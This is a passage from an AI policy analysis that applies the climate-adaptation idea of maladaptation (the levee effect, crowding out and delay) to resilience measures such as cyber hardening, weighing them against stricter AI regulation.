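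Barnett and O’Neill (2010), in *Maladaptation*, use Melbourne's response to water shortages to illustrate five ways in which an adaptation can do harm. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI policy:

| How an adaptation does harm | Possible counterpart in AI policy |
|---|---|
| It increases greenhouse gas emissions | Subsidies for defensive AI also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
| It burdens the most vulnerable | A bank requires passkeys from customers who have no suitable device |
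| It has high opportunity costs | A grant for hardening replaces one for alignment research |
| It weakens the incentive to adapt | Managers neglect manual fallbacks because they trust their backups |
| It limits later choices | A hospital dismisses its analysts and can't leave its AI supplier |

An official who assesses one measure at a time will easily miss most of these effects, because the harm comes from how other people respond to the measure or from what the government leaves undone because of it. Three of them deserve a closer look: false security, crowding out and delay.

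### The levee effect

Flood defences can encourage people to move onto a flood plain, which makes the damage worse if the defences fail. Researchers call this the levee effect. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, and the land behind it holds $10 million of buildings. The expected loss falls from $1 million a year to $100,000. If people then feel safe enough to build until the land holds $200 million of buildings, the expected loss rises to $2 million a year, and one flood can destroy twenty times as much as before.

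A hospital might respond to better security in a similar way, by connecting more equipment to its network or giving AI agents wider permissions. There is some evidence of misplaced confidence in cybersecurity. Veeam, for example, found that security leaders recovered from ransomware less well than they had expected. But this doesn't prove that buying backups made anyone take more risks. To prove that, researchers would have to follow similar organisations before and after some of them improved their defences.

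In AI policy the effect is partly deliberate, since IFP hopes resilience will make some restrictions unnecessary. For example, it argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict deployment of Claude Mythos if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders could have patched them quickly. This may be a fair exchange, since people would get useful models sooner, but a planner who counts faster releases as a benefit shouldn't also count the full gain in safety.

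### Crowding out

A worthwhile measure can do harm by using money or attention that would have achieved more elsewhere. In cybersecurity, for example, even Project Glasswing's correct reports took up time that volunteer maintainers needed to fix flaws.

Legislators' time is scarce too. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. IFP's report refers to more than a dozen bills, either as laws to pass or as models for new ones, on subjects from whistleblowers to power lines. Congress can combine several in one package and may include the controls on chipmaking machines in its yearly defence bill, but each still needs sponsors and negotiations. A busy senator therefore most needs to know where to start, and a list of 23 equally labelled recommendations leaves that out. The call for "almost unlimited" political capital has the same weakness, because no government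 has that much.

The more serious worry is that hardening will take money from alignment research. Neither IFP nor Anthropic gives budget figures that could settle this. A funder could check by asking grant applicants what they would otherwise have done with the money.

### Easy steps and hard ones

Governments may also adopt easy measures to put off difficult ones. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 10 points of harm a year and an easy measure would prevent 2. Over ten years the easy measure prevents 20 points. If it leads legislators to postpone the strict rule by more than two years, the delay allows more harm than the easy measure prevents.

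Preston and colleagues cite reviews of climate plans which found that institutions often declared an intention to adapt without doing so, and mostly avoided investing in the more substantive measures. These findings fit the worry about delay, but they don't establish that the easy measures caused it, since the institutions might have done even less without them.

The record in American AI policy is similarly ambiguous. The government dropped the proposed reporting rule, which was about as easy as regulation gets, after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock observe that almost nobody publicly opposes more testing of AI models, yet a Senate bill to set up a federal testing programme had no serious chance of becoming law. The easy step failed in both cases, so neither is evidence that easy steps displace hard ones.

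Supporters of easy steps reply that harder ones depend on them. A government can't enforce a limit on dangerous models if it has nobody who can test them, and Winter and Bullock point out that it takes years to hire such people and set up secure ways to share information. They ask those who favour much stricter rules to support these preparations while still campaigning for more. In 2012 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, likewise described low-regret measures as "starting points".

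Events since 2024 give this reply some support. California passed a transparency law in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the stricter bill, and New York also passed one. By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that transparency was not enough and that governments should eventually have a way to block or deter the release of unsafe models. The early laws may have made the later proposals easier to accept. But AI also became much more capable in those years, which could explain the change just as well.

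The details of an easy step affect whether it leads to a harder one. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. IFP wants CAISI to draw up guidelines with similar thresholds, but doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to following them, so either could ignore a threshold after a model crossed it. A legislature that wants to keep the harder option open could pass the easy measure now and set a date by which it must vote on the harder one.
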